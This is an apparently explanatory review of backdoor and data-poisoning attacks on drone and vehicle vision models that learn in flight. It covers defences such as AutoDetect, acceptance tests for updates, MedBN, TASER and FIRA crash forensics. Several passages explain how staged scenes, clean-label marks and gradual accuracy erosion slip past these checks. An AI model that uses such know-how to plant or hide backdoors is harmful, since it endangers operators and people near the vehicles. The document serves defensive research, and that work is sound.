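| 40 pixels | 0.95 |

A drone would record the same mark at many sizes. If its camera had a 90-degree field of view and produced pictures this wide, a mark one metre across would be 25 pixels wide at about 6 metres and 15 pixels wide at about 11 metres. AutoDetect would therefore miss it for most of the drone's approach.

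Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such small patterns may not poison a model well enough to matter, though their own attack results cast some doubt on this. With 30 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, the attack on one detector succeeded most often with the smallest pattern, at 39 per cent. But the attacks were erratic overall, and in many cases the poisoned models misclassified clean pictures as frequently as those with the pattern, so the false labels may have caused more of the errors than the pattern did.

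AutoDetect found a checkerboard pattern most easily and had the most trouble with a picture of a banana on a white background, which has less contrast. An attacker staging a scene could use an even plainer pattern, and the researchers did not test patterns designed to avoid the check.

At one setting, AutoDetect correctly classified 95 per cent of the pictures in a half-poisoned test set. If it misclassified clean and poisoned pictures equally often, it would wrongly reject about 26 of the nano-drone's 512 training frames. A check on training data can be stricter than a check on flight decisions, because losing those frames would do little harm, whereas a false alarm that stops a drone in mid-air could end the mission.

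AutoDetect also uses fewer computing resources than the alternatives. PAD, a rival method, would have taken more than a week to process the full test collections, and another needed over 100 GB of memory. But Liezenga and colleagues ran AutoDetect on a finished dataset rather than aboard a drone, and most of their military pictures were taken from the ground. They also did not retrain a detector on the pictures left after filtering to see whether the filtering stopped the attack.

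To use AutoDetect in flight, a drone would need clean pictures of its new surroundings to establish what is normal there. In the military test, just 99 pictures were enough. Someone would have to make sure that the attacker had not staged the drone's clean pictures as well.

### Watching how the vehicle behaves

An attack might also show up in how a vehicle runs. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) measured this on small wheeled robots that use a camera and a neural network to steer along a marked track. They ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The table gives some of the results, with steering deviation in the robot's own control units.

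| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |
| Calculated changes to the camera image, made in software | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Altered steering commands | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |

Of these attacks, an attacker limited to the sensors could carry out only the projection. It changed the steering about 15 times as much as normal variation did, but it hardly affected the computing load because the network ran its usual calculations on a misleading scene. The software attack stood out mainly because it ran its own calculations on the robot's processor.

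That leaves steering as the main clue, but it is ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues measured deviation from normal runs on the same track, and a drone in a new place has no such runs to compare against. A sharp turn may also be the right response to a real obstacle. Above 3 metres per second, the robots' normal steering varied so much that attacks were harder to distinguish, and many drones fly faster than that.

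Nguyen and colleagues did not build a detector from these measurements, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They did not test poisoning, and they leave adaptive attackers to future work. A poisoned model would probably be harder to spot than the projection, since it performs the same calculations as a clean model and may steer normally until the trigger appears. On a drone that learns in flight, each training run would also raise the computing load, even without an attack.

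### Staged scenes with no contradiction

Only the AutoDetect experiments involved poisoned training data.

| Check | Type of attack tested | Test setting | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Evasion | Road vehicles, driving simulator, drone video | Yes |
| VOGUES | Evasion | Vehicle and surveillance footage, physical tests, drone video | Yes |
| VisionGuard, as tested by Xie and colleagues | Evasion | Drone simulator | Yes |
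| AutoDetect | Poisoning, with digital patterns | Photographs | No |
| Behavioural signatures | Evasion and software attacks, with no detector built | Small wheeled robots | No |

The evasion results don't carry over to poisoning, because a poisoning attack doesn't have to cause a false judgement straight away, as an evasion attack does. When the enemy marks its tanks, the model correctly labels each one as a target. The tank's apparent distance would match a rangefinder's reading, and it moves like a tank and has all the right parts. If the mark looks ordinary, an image check won't detect the attack either. An army that paints its insignia on its vehicles could produce the same frames, so no threshold can distinguish the two cases.

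Disagreement between sensors can be equally uninformative. In the simulated obstacle-avoidance attack, the camera and the distance sensor disagreed even though both were right, because the marked obstacle was below the flight path. A crude comparison would raise an alarm, but also for every harmless obstacle beneath the drone. A more precise comparison would show that both readings were correct, and the frame would enter the training data.

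Muller and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in VOGUES. They excluded fake objects from its scope because they modelled it on human perception, and a good fake can look real to a person. Staged objects are even harder to detect because they are real.

The marked tanks are suspicious because the mark appears every time a tank does. A single frame can't show this pattern, so a check would have to compare many frames and then decide which of the many things that regularly appear together do so for innocent reasons.

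Input checks could still limit the harm when the attacker later exploits the poisoned model. If the model classifies a blocked path as clear, a distance sensor that detects something 2 metres ahead contradicts it. PercepGuard might detect that an object labelled "person" moves like a vehicle. Neither check would help if the model misclassified a flat roof as a landing pad, because a real pad would give the same distance readings and also be stationary.

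This later protection works only if the check stays independent of the model. If both learn from the same staged frames, the check could learn the same false association. Freezing the check avoids that, but a frozen check may raise more false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings, as PercepGuard did when it was moved from simulated to real roads.

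## Limiting what the model may learn in flight

A staged scene with correct labels can pass every input check, so its frames may well reach the training data. Designers can still limit how much those frames change the model. The strictest limit bans learning in flight, and the loosest lets the model learn from everything except the most suspicious examples.

### Freezing the model

Freezing the weights is the only defence that rules out in-flight poisoning completely, and it needs no computation. However, it makes the model less accurate wherever the surroundings differ from the training data. The nano-drone, for instance, reduced its position error by about a quarter by learning in flight, which it could not have done with frozen weights.

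Some options fall between freezing the model and letting it learn throughout the flight. An operator can retrain the model on the ground between missions, which leaves time to inspect the frames and test the result, although the billboard experiment showed that a model can still learn a staged association when people label the frames carefully. Or the drone can learn only during the first part of its mission, as the nano-drone does, and the operator can choose where that part takes place. A fenced yard would keep most attackers out, but it would have to resemble the mission area, or the drone would adapt to the wrong surroundings.

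European guidance for civil drones also favours freezing the model. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sets out its expectations for machine learning in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers models that learn offline and are frozen when EASA approves them. It explicitly excludes online learning, so it does not cover a drone that learns in flight. It also excludes what EASA calls Level 3 AI, which makes and carries out decisions with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved.

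Two later EASA documents widen the scope in other ways. NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes detailed rules on trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers systems that assist people or work with them and that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. According to EASA's announcement (2026), it adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Neither description mentions online learning. Reinforcement learning does not have to happen in flight, because a developer can do all of it in a simulator and freeze the model before release.

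The exclusion in Issue 02 is therefore the clearest statement of EASA's position, though it isn't a ban. EASA presents the paper as early guidance, so a manufacturer could still propose a drone that learns in flight but would have no agreed way to show that the drone was safe. The US FAA takes a similar position. EASA's position could still change, since AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the NPA closed in March 2026 and that EASA has not yet responded to them.

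### Testing each update before using it

A drone can also learn in flight without trusting the result straight away:

1. Before take-off, engineers store a set of correctly labelled images that no attacker could have influenced.
2. During the mission, the drone trains a copy of its model and keeps flying on the old version.
3. It tests the copy on the stored images.
4. If accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin, the drone deletes the copy and the frames that produced it. Otherwise the copy takes over.

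The drone should delete the frames so that the next update doesn't train on the same staged scene. It should also compare every updated copy with the ground-station model. If it compared each copy only with the previous version and allowed accuracy to fall by 2 percentage points, an attacker could lower accuracy by 1.5 points per update. After ten updates, accuracy would be 15 points lower, even though every copy had passed the test.

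In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance, drifting data and cyber threats after deployment. Applicants could offer an acceptance test of this kind as one answer.

The four simulated drone attacks suggest what this defence would catch. Huang and colleagues did not test it, but they measured accuracy on clean images from before the flight, which the drone would have in storage. The table shows the change in accuracy from the ground-station model, in percentage points, and the outcome if the drone allowed a fall of up to 5 points.

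| Mission | Change after learning without an attack | Change after poisoning | Poisoned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local navigation | +0.5 | −23.6 | Rejected |
| Automatic landing | +2.8 | −12.1 | Rejected |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0 | −5.8 | Narrowly rejected |
| Target following | 0 | 0 | Accepted |

All four healthy updates would pass. The obstacle-avoidance result depends on how many images the drone stores, because a small set gives a noisy measurement. Suppose the drone stores 100 images and rejects any copy that gets six or more wrong. The healthy model would fail less than 1 per cent of the time, but the poisoned one would pass about 24 per cent of the time by chance. With 500 images and a cut-off of 20 mistakes, the test would rarely reject the healthy model or pass the poisoned one, provided the images were varied enough to count as separate trials.

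More test images would not expose the attack on target following, the most successful of the four, because poisoning left accuracy on clean images unchanged. Engineers could catch it by testing on images that contain the trigger, but they don't know what the trigger is.

False rejections could also be a problem outside the simulator. If the stored images all show summer, a model that adapts to snow may do slightly worse on them, and the update may be rejected. An operator can widen the margin to allow real adaptation, but this also lets in more poison. The simulated drones flew in surroundings like those in their training data, so the simulation did not test this trade-off.

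Enforcing these limits takes little memory or computing time, even on a nano-drone. A hundred full camera frames take up about 1.5 MB, and the perception model can process them in roughly two seconds. Because only the last layer changes, the drone could instead store that layer's inputs, which take up about 0.2 MB. A spare copy of the layer's roughly 7,700 weights would take up about 31 KB more.

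### Restricting which layers may change

The nano-drone trains only its last layer to save memory, but this restriction might also protect it from poisoning. The best evidence comes from the simulated car that learned from billboards. It misread fewer traffic lights when only a fifth of its weights could change, though it still misread about one in four. Nobody has measured the effect on a drone. The restriction seems to sacrifice little flight performance, since the nano-drone flew better when it adapted only its last layer than when it adapted all its weights.

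The two-weight classifier shows why this protection is limited. Like a last layer trained on its own, it receives two fixed features, the shape and the trigger, and training changes only the weight on each. Three staged frames were still enough to teach it the trigger. Freezing the earlier layers therefore blocks only triggers that those layers barely respond to, and a network trained on varied images probably responds to most bold shapes and patterns.

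Freezing the earlier layers can also help an attacker, because a stolen copy of them stays accurate for the whole mission. The attacker can use the copy to look for marks that produce a strong response.

Which layers to freeze depends on how the model learns. The nano-drone freezes its early layers. For models that recompute their batch statistics, Wu and colleagues found that their attack disturbed the later layers most, so they held the statistics in those layers fixed.

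### Statistics that resist a few extreme values

Park and colleagues replaced a batch's mean with its median, the middle value when all the values are in order, because one extreme value can move the mean a long way. They call the method MedBN, for median batch normalisation.

In the earlier batch of ten frames, changing one 3 to 21 raised the mean enough to hide the landing-pad marking in the untouched frames. In order, the changed batch is

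1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 21

The two middle values are 1 and 3, so the median is 2, the same as before the attack. An untouched value of 3 is still above the median, so its output is still positive and the next layer still detects the marking.

The output can still weaken, because the layer also divides by a measure of spread. If that measure is the square root of the average squared distance from the median, it rises from 1 to 6.1, and the output for an input of 3 falls from +1 to +0.16.

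The median can also move. If the attacker had changed one of the 1s to 21 instead of one of the 3s, both middle values would be 3, and each untouched 3 would come out as exactly 0. As long as the manipulated values are a minority, the median stays within the range of the ordinary values, but that range may be wide enough to hide a marking. The median does not help when every frame in a batch shows the same roof, because the mean and the median are then almost equal.

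Park and colleagues report that MedBN made existing adaptation methods much more robust. MedBN works with most methods that adapt batch normalisation layers. The best results on all their benchmarks came from combining it with SoTTA, a method designed for streams that include irrelevant images. The tests used image datasets and involved no drones or vehicles.

Wu and colleagues tried several countermeasures to their own Distribution Invading Attack. One of them blends the batch's statistics with those from training, which the attacker cannot change:

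μ(blended) = τ · μ(training) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

The variance follows the same rule, and τ sets how much the training data counts. Blending makes the model safer but gives up some of its ability to adapt. If τ = 0.6 and the training mean was 2, the attacked batch has a blended mean of 2.72, and the untouched 3s stay just above it. But if the training mean was 4, the original batch would have a blended mean of 3.2, and the 3s would come out negative even without an attack.

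The table gives their results on ImageNet-C, with 200 images in each batch.

| Countermeasure | Effect on the attack | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training the starting model on heavily varied images | With 10 malicious images, success fell only from 99% to between 96% and 98% | Very little protection |
| Training the starting model on deliberately manipulated images (adversarial training) | With 8 malicious images, success fell by about 80% | Success still above 70% with 32 malicious images |
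| Adversarial training, plus blending with τ = 0.6 | With 20 malicious images, success was about 20% | Accuracy fell if τ was higher |
| Blending, plus training statistics alone in 8 later layers | With 20 malicious images, success on an ordinary model fell by about 40% | About 2% of accuracy, even with 16 layers |

On an ordinary model, 20 malicious images succeeded every time without any defence. Combining blending with fixed later layers cut this to about half the trials, with almost no loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adds more images can still succeed with high probability.

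Most of these tests used the method that only recomputes its batch statistics, so the results give little evidence about lasting poisoning. Nguyen and Nguyen also report that their trigger-based attack remained effective against existing defences.

Wu and colleagues also mention a stricter option. Some methods adapt to each image separately, so a malicious image can't affect the predictions for others. These methods are usually less accurate than those that use a batch.

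### Cleaning the training examples

The loosest limit lets the whole model learn but first removes examples that look poisoned. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that learn one task after another, when a small share of each task's data may carry a backdoor. The method doesn't need the images from earlier tasks.

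The method starts with a large pre-trained network that never changes, and adds a small trainable module, called an expert, for each new task. Before training the expert, it sorts the new examples:

1. It takes all the examples with the same label and describes each by the features that the fixed network finds in it.
2. It splits them into two groups by similarity.
3. It marks the tighter group as suspicious. Examples that share a trigger tend to resemble each other, and ordinary examples vary more.
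4. If the smaller group holds more than 35 per cent of the examples, the method usually keeps them all, because an ordinary class can have two natural halves.

The expert trains on the unsuspicious examples first. The method then rechecks the suspicious ones, corrects labels that seem wrong, and readmits any example whose update would agree well enough with what the model has already learned. This keeps useful data that a simple filter would discard.

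Lin and colleagues report that their method beat strong continual-learning baselines on several benchmarks, both with and without poisoned data. They tested it on image collections rather than on a drone.

Scenes staged for a drone would break several of the method's assumptions. The delivery drone might have 100 frames labelled "landing pad", 20 of which show the attacker's sign beside the pad. The method sets those 20 aside if they form the tighter group. If the attacker stages 40 of the 100, the smaller group exceeds the 35 per cent limit and the method probably keeps everything. Lin and colleagues designed the method for small shares of poison, but a sensor-only attacker with a good position could poison a larger share during a short learning phase.

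When every tank carries the mark, there is no unmarked group to separate from the marked one, so the two groups would reflect some other difference, such as viewing angle. The method can also flag harmless footage, because thirty frames of one pad from a hovering drone are nearly identical and form the kind of tight group it treats as suspicious. Correcting labels would not help against clean-label poisoning either.

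An expert that has learned a backdoor is hard to repair because the method freezes each expert after its task. Freezing keeps later learning from overwriting the expert, including any backdoor in it. Lin and colleagues see similar risks in replay and in protecting important weights. A designer who prevents forgetting may therefore also prevent ordinary backdoors from fading on their own.

### When drones share what they learn

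Drones that pool their learning can pass the damage from a staged scene on to others that were never near it.

In a hypothetical group of ten drones, each runs the two-weight classifier and replaces its weights with the group's average after every round of learning. Only one drone flies past the staged scene. If learning adds 0.5 to its trigger weight in each round, and the other nine never see the trigger and leave that weight alone, every drone has a trigger weight of 0.05 after one round and 0.5 after ten. That is close to the 0.51 that was enough to fool the single classifier. The real increase would slow down as the classifier became more confident.

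Some swarms have no central server, and each drone exchanges updates only with those in radio range. Poison then spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Many defences from ordinary federated learning can't be used here because they compare every participant's update and discard the odd ones, which requires collecting all the updates in one place. Other defences track each participant's reliability over time, which is hard when drones keep joining, leaving and moving out of range.

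Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, developed a defence for this kind of swarm. An update is a long list of numbers, one for each weight. TASER uses a standard transformation, the discrete cosine transform, to rewrite the list as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Each wave has a coefficient that says how much of it the update contains. A drone computes the coefficients separately for several small batches of its own data and scores each wave by

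score = Σ g² + |Σ g|

where g is the wave's coefficient in one batch. If two batches give 2 and 2, the score is 8 + 4 = 12. If they give 2 and −2, it is 8 + 0 = 8. The score therefore favours waves that are both strong and consistent.

The drone keeps only the top-scoring waves, requests only those waves' coefficients from its neighbours, combines them and converts the result back into an update. If a neighbour's backdoor depends on other waves, the drone never receives that part. Huang and Yang found that attackers who disguise their updates as normal ones tend to push the malicious part into a narrow band of medium-speed waves, where it is easier to remove.

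TASER was tested in a simulation with 200 participants learning to classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) or handwritten characters (EMNIST). Forty participants were malicious, and 30 per cent of each one's data was poisoned. TASER kept the attack success rate below 20 per cent on both datasets. It reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent on the photographs and hardly at all on the characters. Several established defences that screen for unusual updates did little to stop the attack, and sometimes made it more successful than it was with no defence, because they misclassified malicious participants as honest.

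The share of waves that each drone keeps needs careful tuning. On the photographs, keeping 10 per cent held the attack to about 15 per cent, keeping 30 per cent let part of the backdoor survive, and keeping 5 per cent badly damaged ordinary accuracy. TASER lowers the share when the radio link is weak, which could push a drone below the safe range, although sending fewer coefficients is otherwise an advantage in a swarm.

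Huang and Yang ran their experiments on a server with a large graphics processor. They did not measure how long the calculations take on a drone or test the method over a real radio network.

They also assume that the attacker controls the malicious drones and can shape the updates they send, which a sensor-only attacker can't do. A drone that has trained on a staged scene runs unaltered software and sends an unaltered update, so there is no disguise to detect. One of the two attacks they tested relies on unusual training examples and is somewhat closer to a staged scene, and TASER held that one below 20 per cent too.

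TASER would probably not clean the drone that recorded the scene. If the trigger appears in most of that drone's batches, the waves that carry it will be strong and consistent, so they will score highly. The same could happen across a fleet of delivery drones that fly past the same roof every day, because each of them would request the poisoned part of its neighbours' updates.

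## Finding out after a crash whether the model was poisoned

If these limits fail and the drone crashes, the best evidence may be gone, because the weights it used for its last decisions existed only on board. Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* describes a crash in a remote field that destroys the drone's onboard computer. In a war, the enemy may have the wreck. The operator still has the ground-station model, but testing it won't show what the drone learned after take-off.

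FIRA, the crash-investigation method that Huang and colleagues developed, sends part of the changed model to the ground while the drone is flying. It needs the drone's firmware but not the source code, which buyers often don't get. It also works without information about how the drone learns or how the attacker poisoned the model.

### Mapping the software and the model before take-off

A drone's flight software consists of hundreds of modules that mostly communicate through named channels. The camera module, for example, publishes a picture on one channel, and every module subscribed to that channel receives it. FIRA searches the firmware for the functions that publish and subscribe, and builds a graph of which modules can influence which others. It found all 413 modules in one version of PX4. In the other three firmware versions, it listed five modules too many, out of 400 to 609, mostly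 because it counted code templates as working modules.

This graph also has to include the perception model, but the model has too many neurons to add individually. FIRA therefore groups the neurons that together detect one visual feature (an output channel of a convolutional layer). It runs test images through the ground-station model, estimates how much each group contributes to each possible output, and ranks the groups. It then adds the top groups to the graph between the camera's channel and the channel that carries the model's decisions, so the graph runs from the camera to the motors.

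The ranking uses the ground-station model, so it can miss groups that become important only during the flight, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. This weakness matters because a backdoor learned in flight could depend on those groups.

### Sending weights over a slow link

Huang and colleagues illustrate the bandwidth problem with one large layer of MobileNetV2, the network in their simulated drones. They count 960 groups in the layer and store each weight in 4 bytes:

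one group = 3 × 3 × 160 weights × 4 bytes = 5,760 bytes

one layer = 960 × 5,760 bytes = 5.53 megabytes

At eight bits to a byte, the layer is 44 megabits. Sending it once would take about 9 seconds on the fastest link they consider typical (5 megabits per second) and 3 minutes on the slowest (0.25).

The paper then multiplies 5.53 by 17 layers and gives the total as more than "80 Mb" per update, about 15 times what a typical link can carry if the model updates every second. But 5.53 × 17 is 94 megabytes, or 752 megabits, which is 150 times what the fastest link can carry in one second.

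That corrected figure is too high because not all 17 layers are as large as this one. The standard version of MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million weights, or 14 megabytes. Sending them all would take 22 seconds on the fastest link and seven and a half minutes on the slowest. That is still too slow to repeat after every update, so FIRA has to choose which ones to send.

It sends the highest-ranked groups and favours the deeper layers, which respond to more complex features. The groups share the link with messages from the flight software, which FIRA also rations. A module counts for more if it has many connections in the graph: one with 20 connections gets a weight of 20/92, or 0.22, because the best-connected module has 92. The battery module, with two connections, gets 0.02. The time between a module's messages is then

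interval = B × usual interval / (w × (1 + change))

where B is the bandwidth, w is the module's weight, and "change" measures how much its readings have just changed. A motor running steadily therefore reports rarely, and one that suddenly speeds up reports often. (As printed, the formula makes messages less frequent on a faster link, so B probably belongs below the line.)

At 0.1 megabits per second, FIRA selects about 70 groups, or 100,000 weights, to transfer. The paper reports an average transfer time of 1.8 seconds, but by its own figures 70 groups total 3.2 megabits, which would take at least 32 seconds at that speed. A drone that updated its model every eight seconds would go through four updates in that time, so investigators could end up examining weights that were no longer in use when the drone crashed.

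The paper also reports no visible increase in processor use during flight. That measurement comes from the computer that ran the simulation, which had 128 GB of memory and a workstation graphics card, so it is weak evidence of the load on a drone's companion computer.

A drone that learns less is much easier to investigate. The person-following nano-drone trains once per flight and changes only its last layer, so it could send all the changed weights in one second over a 0.25-megabit link. The ground station would then have an exact copy of the model, and investigators would not have to guess which weights matter.

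### Tracing back from the motors

After a crash, FIRA works backwards through the messages that reached the ground:

1. Find the moment when a motor's power went outside its normal limits.
2. Use the graph to find the modules that send commands to the motors, and look for messages from them shortly before that moment.
3. Do the same for the modules that influence those modules, and so on, dropping any path on which no message was sent at the relevant time.
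4. If the trail reaches the perception model, rebuild the model and examine it.

In the simulated crashes, the trail was 6 to 10 modules long. For the drone that follows tanks, it ran from the camera through the target-following model to the controllers and the motors.

A trail like this shows that the model gave a command before the failure, but not that the command was wrong. When a model is steering the drone, its commands come before almost any crash, whatever the cause. Huang and colleagues warn that investigators could wrongly blame the model for a crash caused by wind or a drained battery. Showing that the model was at fault therefore depends on the fourth step.

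The first step could also fail. If the drone loses its target and hovers until someone captures it, as in the tank example, its motors may never do anything abnormal.

### A partial copy of the poisoned model

FIRA rebuilds the model by copying the groups of weights that arrived just before the crash over the same groups in the ground-station model. All the other weights stay as they were before take-off, so the rebuilt model contains both old and new weights.

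The mixture contains only a weak version of the backdoor. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer on one version of PX4. Each range runs from the slowest to the fastest link tested for that mission.

| Mission | Groups sent, of 960 | Trigger works on the rebuilt model | Trigger works on the fully updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | 140–320 | 14–24% | 82% |
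| Obstacle avoidance | 70–140 | 16–22% | 61% |
| Local navigation | 72–150 | 14–19% | 56% |
| Target following | 70–140 | 11–19% | 96% |

The trigger worked on the rebuilt models at most 3 per cent of the time before poisoning, so some of the backdoor clearly reaches the ground. But investigators don't have the trigger, so they can't repeat this measurement and need a way to find a backdoor without it.

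FIRA can work with any backdoor scanner. For the experiments, Huang and colleagues used the one that Liu, Lee and colleagues introduced in *ABS* (2019). ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, and in simplified form it works like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary image, artificially raise the value of one neuron, and see how the model's answer changes. A neuron is suspicious if it pushes the model towards one particular answer whatever the image shows.
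2. Calculate a visual pattern that activates the suspicious neuron.
3. Add the pattern to other ordinary images and count how many of them the model now gives that same answer. If nearly all of them change, the model probably has a backdoor.

This method suits a crash investigation because it needs only the model and one ordinary image for each category. In tests on 177 models with backdoors and 144 without, the calculated pattern changed the model's answer for at least 90 per cent of images in almost every group of backdoored models.

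But some clean models also scored high. In one group of 20, two reached 80 per cent. For some of the high scorers, the calculated pattern looked like a deer's antlers. Most of the deer in the training pictures had antlers, so even without poisoning the models had learned to classify anything with antlers as a deer. A clean landing model could also look suspicious if the marking painted on every real pad is enough to make it detect a pad anywhere.

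ABS is also designed for triggers that work on almost any image, but the trigger in the rebuilt models worked on less than a quarter of them, so it is a little surprising that the scan did as well as it did. One possible reason is that ABS calculates the most effective pattern it can, which may be stronger than the attacker's real trigger. Huang and colleagues don't report the scanner's scores or the threshold for calling a model poisoned, so it is hard to judge how close the scores were to the threshold.

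The ABS scan also isn't well suited to the tank story. It looks for a pattern that causes an error when added, but the tank drone fails because the enemy has removed the mark.

### Forty-six of 48

FIRA found the right cause in 46 of the 48 simulated crashes, or 95.8 per cent.

One miss was a landing crash at the lowest bandwidth tested for that mission. The landing model had ten possible answers, and the drone crashed because the model gave answer 6 when there was no pad. The scan found that the model was poisoned, but only towards answers 2 and 4. With more bandwidth, enough groups reached the ground for the scan to find answer 6 as well.

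The other miss was a target-following crash. The scan found no backdoor at 0.2 megabits per second, even though it succeeded at both 0.1 and 0.3. Huang and colleagues explain that the extra groups sent at 0.2 behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning in the top 70. But those groups should also have been in the set sent at 0.3, where they didn't hide the signs. The scan may be unreliable when so little of the backdoor is present.

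The landing results are also less precise than they appear from the headline figure. Across the 12 landing cases, the scan flagged two to seven of the nine possible wrong answers, with an average of five. The attack had poisoned several answers at once, so a long list isn't necessarily wrong, but it is quite likely to include the answer that caused the crash just by chance.

The 48 cases combine the same four missions with four firmware versions and three bandwidths, but bandwidth affects how much evidence reaches the ground, not why the drone crashed. The paper gives a single true cause for each pair of firmware and mission, so the total is closer to 16 different crashes, 14 of which FIRA explained at every bandwidth. All the simulated crashes involved convolutional networks that process camera images. Huang and colleagues expect that the method could extend to other kinds of network, but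 they have not tested it on those or on models that use laser scanners or motion sensors.

### No crash with a clean model

Every one of the 48 crashes involved a poisoned model. A program that answered "poisoned" every time, without looking at any data, would have been right about all 48 models. The experiment therefore measures how often FIRA misses a poisoned model, but not how often it would blame a clean one. (The paper does give a false positive rate of 0.82 per cent, but that is the share of software modules that FIRA wrongly included in its graphs.)

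Georgia Tech's announcement says that in tests FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues", a claim that goes further than the paper. The published experiments can't support it, because none of the crashes had an environmental or mechanical cause. FIRA might well be able to tell the difference, but showing this would require crashes caused by wind, failed motors and ordinary model errors, with a scan of the clean model after each one.

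The closest thing to such a control is a step in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026), which gives instructions for re-running the experiments. The step updates a clean model with clean weights and measures its accuracy on images with and without the trigger. This comparison can separate clean updates from poisoned ones, but only for someone who already has images of the attacker's trigger.

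The missing false-alarm rate matters because poisoning is probably a rare cause of crashes. Suppose that 1,000 learning drones crash and poisoning caused 10 of the crashes. If the scan catches all 10 poisoned models but also flags 5 per cent of the 990 clean ones, about 50 of the 60 models it flags will be clean. The 5 per cent is invented, but the clean models that scored 80 per cent on ABS show that false alarms are a realistic worry.

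Even if a scan correctly finds a backdoor, investigators would still have to show that it contributed to the crash, since the drone could have crashed for another reason, such as a dead battery. They also can't tell from the scan whether anyone planted the backdoor on purpose, because a model could learn to rely on an army's ordinary insignia without anyone intending it.

The last few camera frames would help with the first question. Investigators could run the ground-station model and the drone's final model on them and check whether only the final one makes the mistake that caused the crash. FIRA does not send frames, because video would overload the link, but a few small ones might fit. A full frame from the nano-drone's camera is about 15 KB, which takes about half a second to send at 0.25 megabits per second. The comparison would need a faithful copy of the final model, though. The trigger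 rarely worked on FIRA's rebuilt models, so the mistake would usually not reappear.

### Earlier forensics for crashes and for poisoned data

FIRA combines two older lines of work, one on drone crashes and the other on poisoned training data.

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool that looks for programming errors in a drone's control software. In one case, an operator raised a control setting to make up for the weight of a package the drone had picked up. The drone flew normally in a straight line, but became unstable during a planned right-angle turn and crashed. MAYDAY traced the instability back through thousands of control cycles to the changed setting. It narrowed the search to 89 lines of code, where the investigators found that the software accepted any value for the setting without checking it.

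As with poisoning, the damage from this error came long after its cause. MAYDAY handled all ten accidents in its tests, each caused by a real ArduPilot bug, and left investigators 22 to 137 lines of code to read. But a poisoned model has no faulty line of code to find, and Kim and colleagues describe MAYDAY as unsuitable for attacks on sensors.

MAYDAY also works only if investigators recover the drone's logs, so it can't help when the drone can't be recovered. It records about 743 KB (5.9 megabits) per second, too much for even the fastest of FIRA's typical links to carry.

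Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, worked on the other half of the problem. They start from one image that a model got wrong and look for the training examples responsible:

1. Sort the training examples into groups according to how each one affects the model's weights.
2. Make the model "unlearn" one group, which approximates training it without those examples.
3. If the model still makes the same mistake, the group is innocent, so discard it.
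4. Split what remains and repeat until only the examples behind the mistake are left.

Across six kinds of poisoning attack, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples this method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. It also worked on a backdoor with a physical trigger, where Neural Cleanse, a scanner the researchers adapted for comparison, found no trigger. FIRA used a different scanner, ABS, which also searches for a pattern to add to an image. Its own tests used patterns and filters applied to image files, so it is unclear how well ABS finds a trigger that a model learned from real objects.

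Shan and colleagues ran the kind of control that FIRA lacks, testing their method on mistakes that poisoning had not caused. For each of five datasets, they used 100 images from each of four evasion attacks and 100 ordinary errors. The method classified none of these as poisoning. The researchers still recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it, because an attacker might stage a "false flag" that points to an innocent supplier of data.

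The method needs the final model, all the training data and the misjudged image, and a crash can destroy all three. A drone that learns from a small set of examples, like the nano-drone, could transmit those examples to the ground before a crash. The nano-drone keeps no pictures, but if it attached a time and position to each example, investigators would know where to look for a staged object. That object, or a photograph of it, would be much better evidence of intent than anything in the model's weights.

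The marked tanks would still be a difficult case, because Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls at most half of the training data, but the mark may be on every target the drone films.

When drones share what they learn, investigators first have to find out which drone the poison came from. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents the first forensic method for that setting. The method is designed to find malicious participants, not honest drones with bad data, but if it did identify a drone that had flown past a staged scene, investigators could use the drone's flight path to find the scene.
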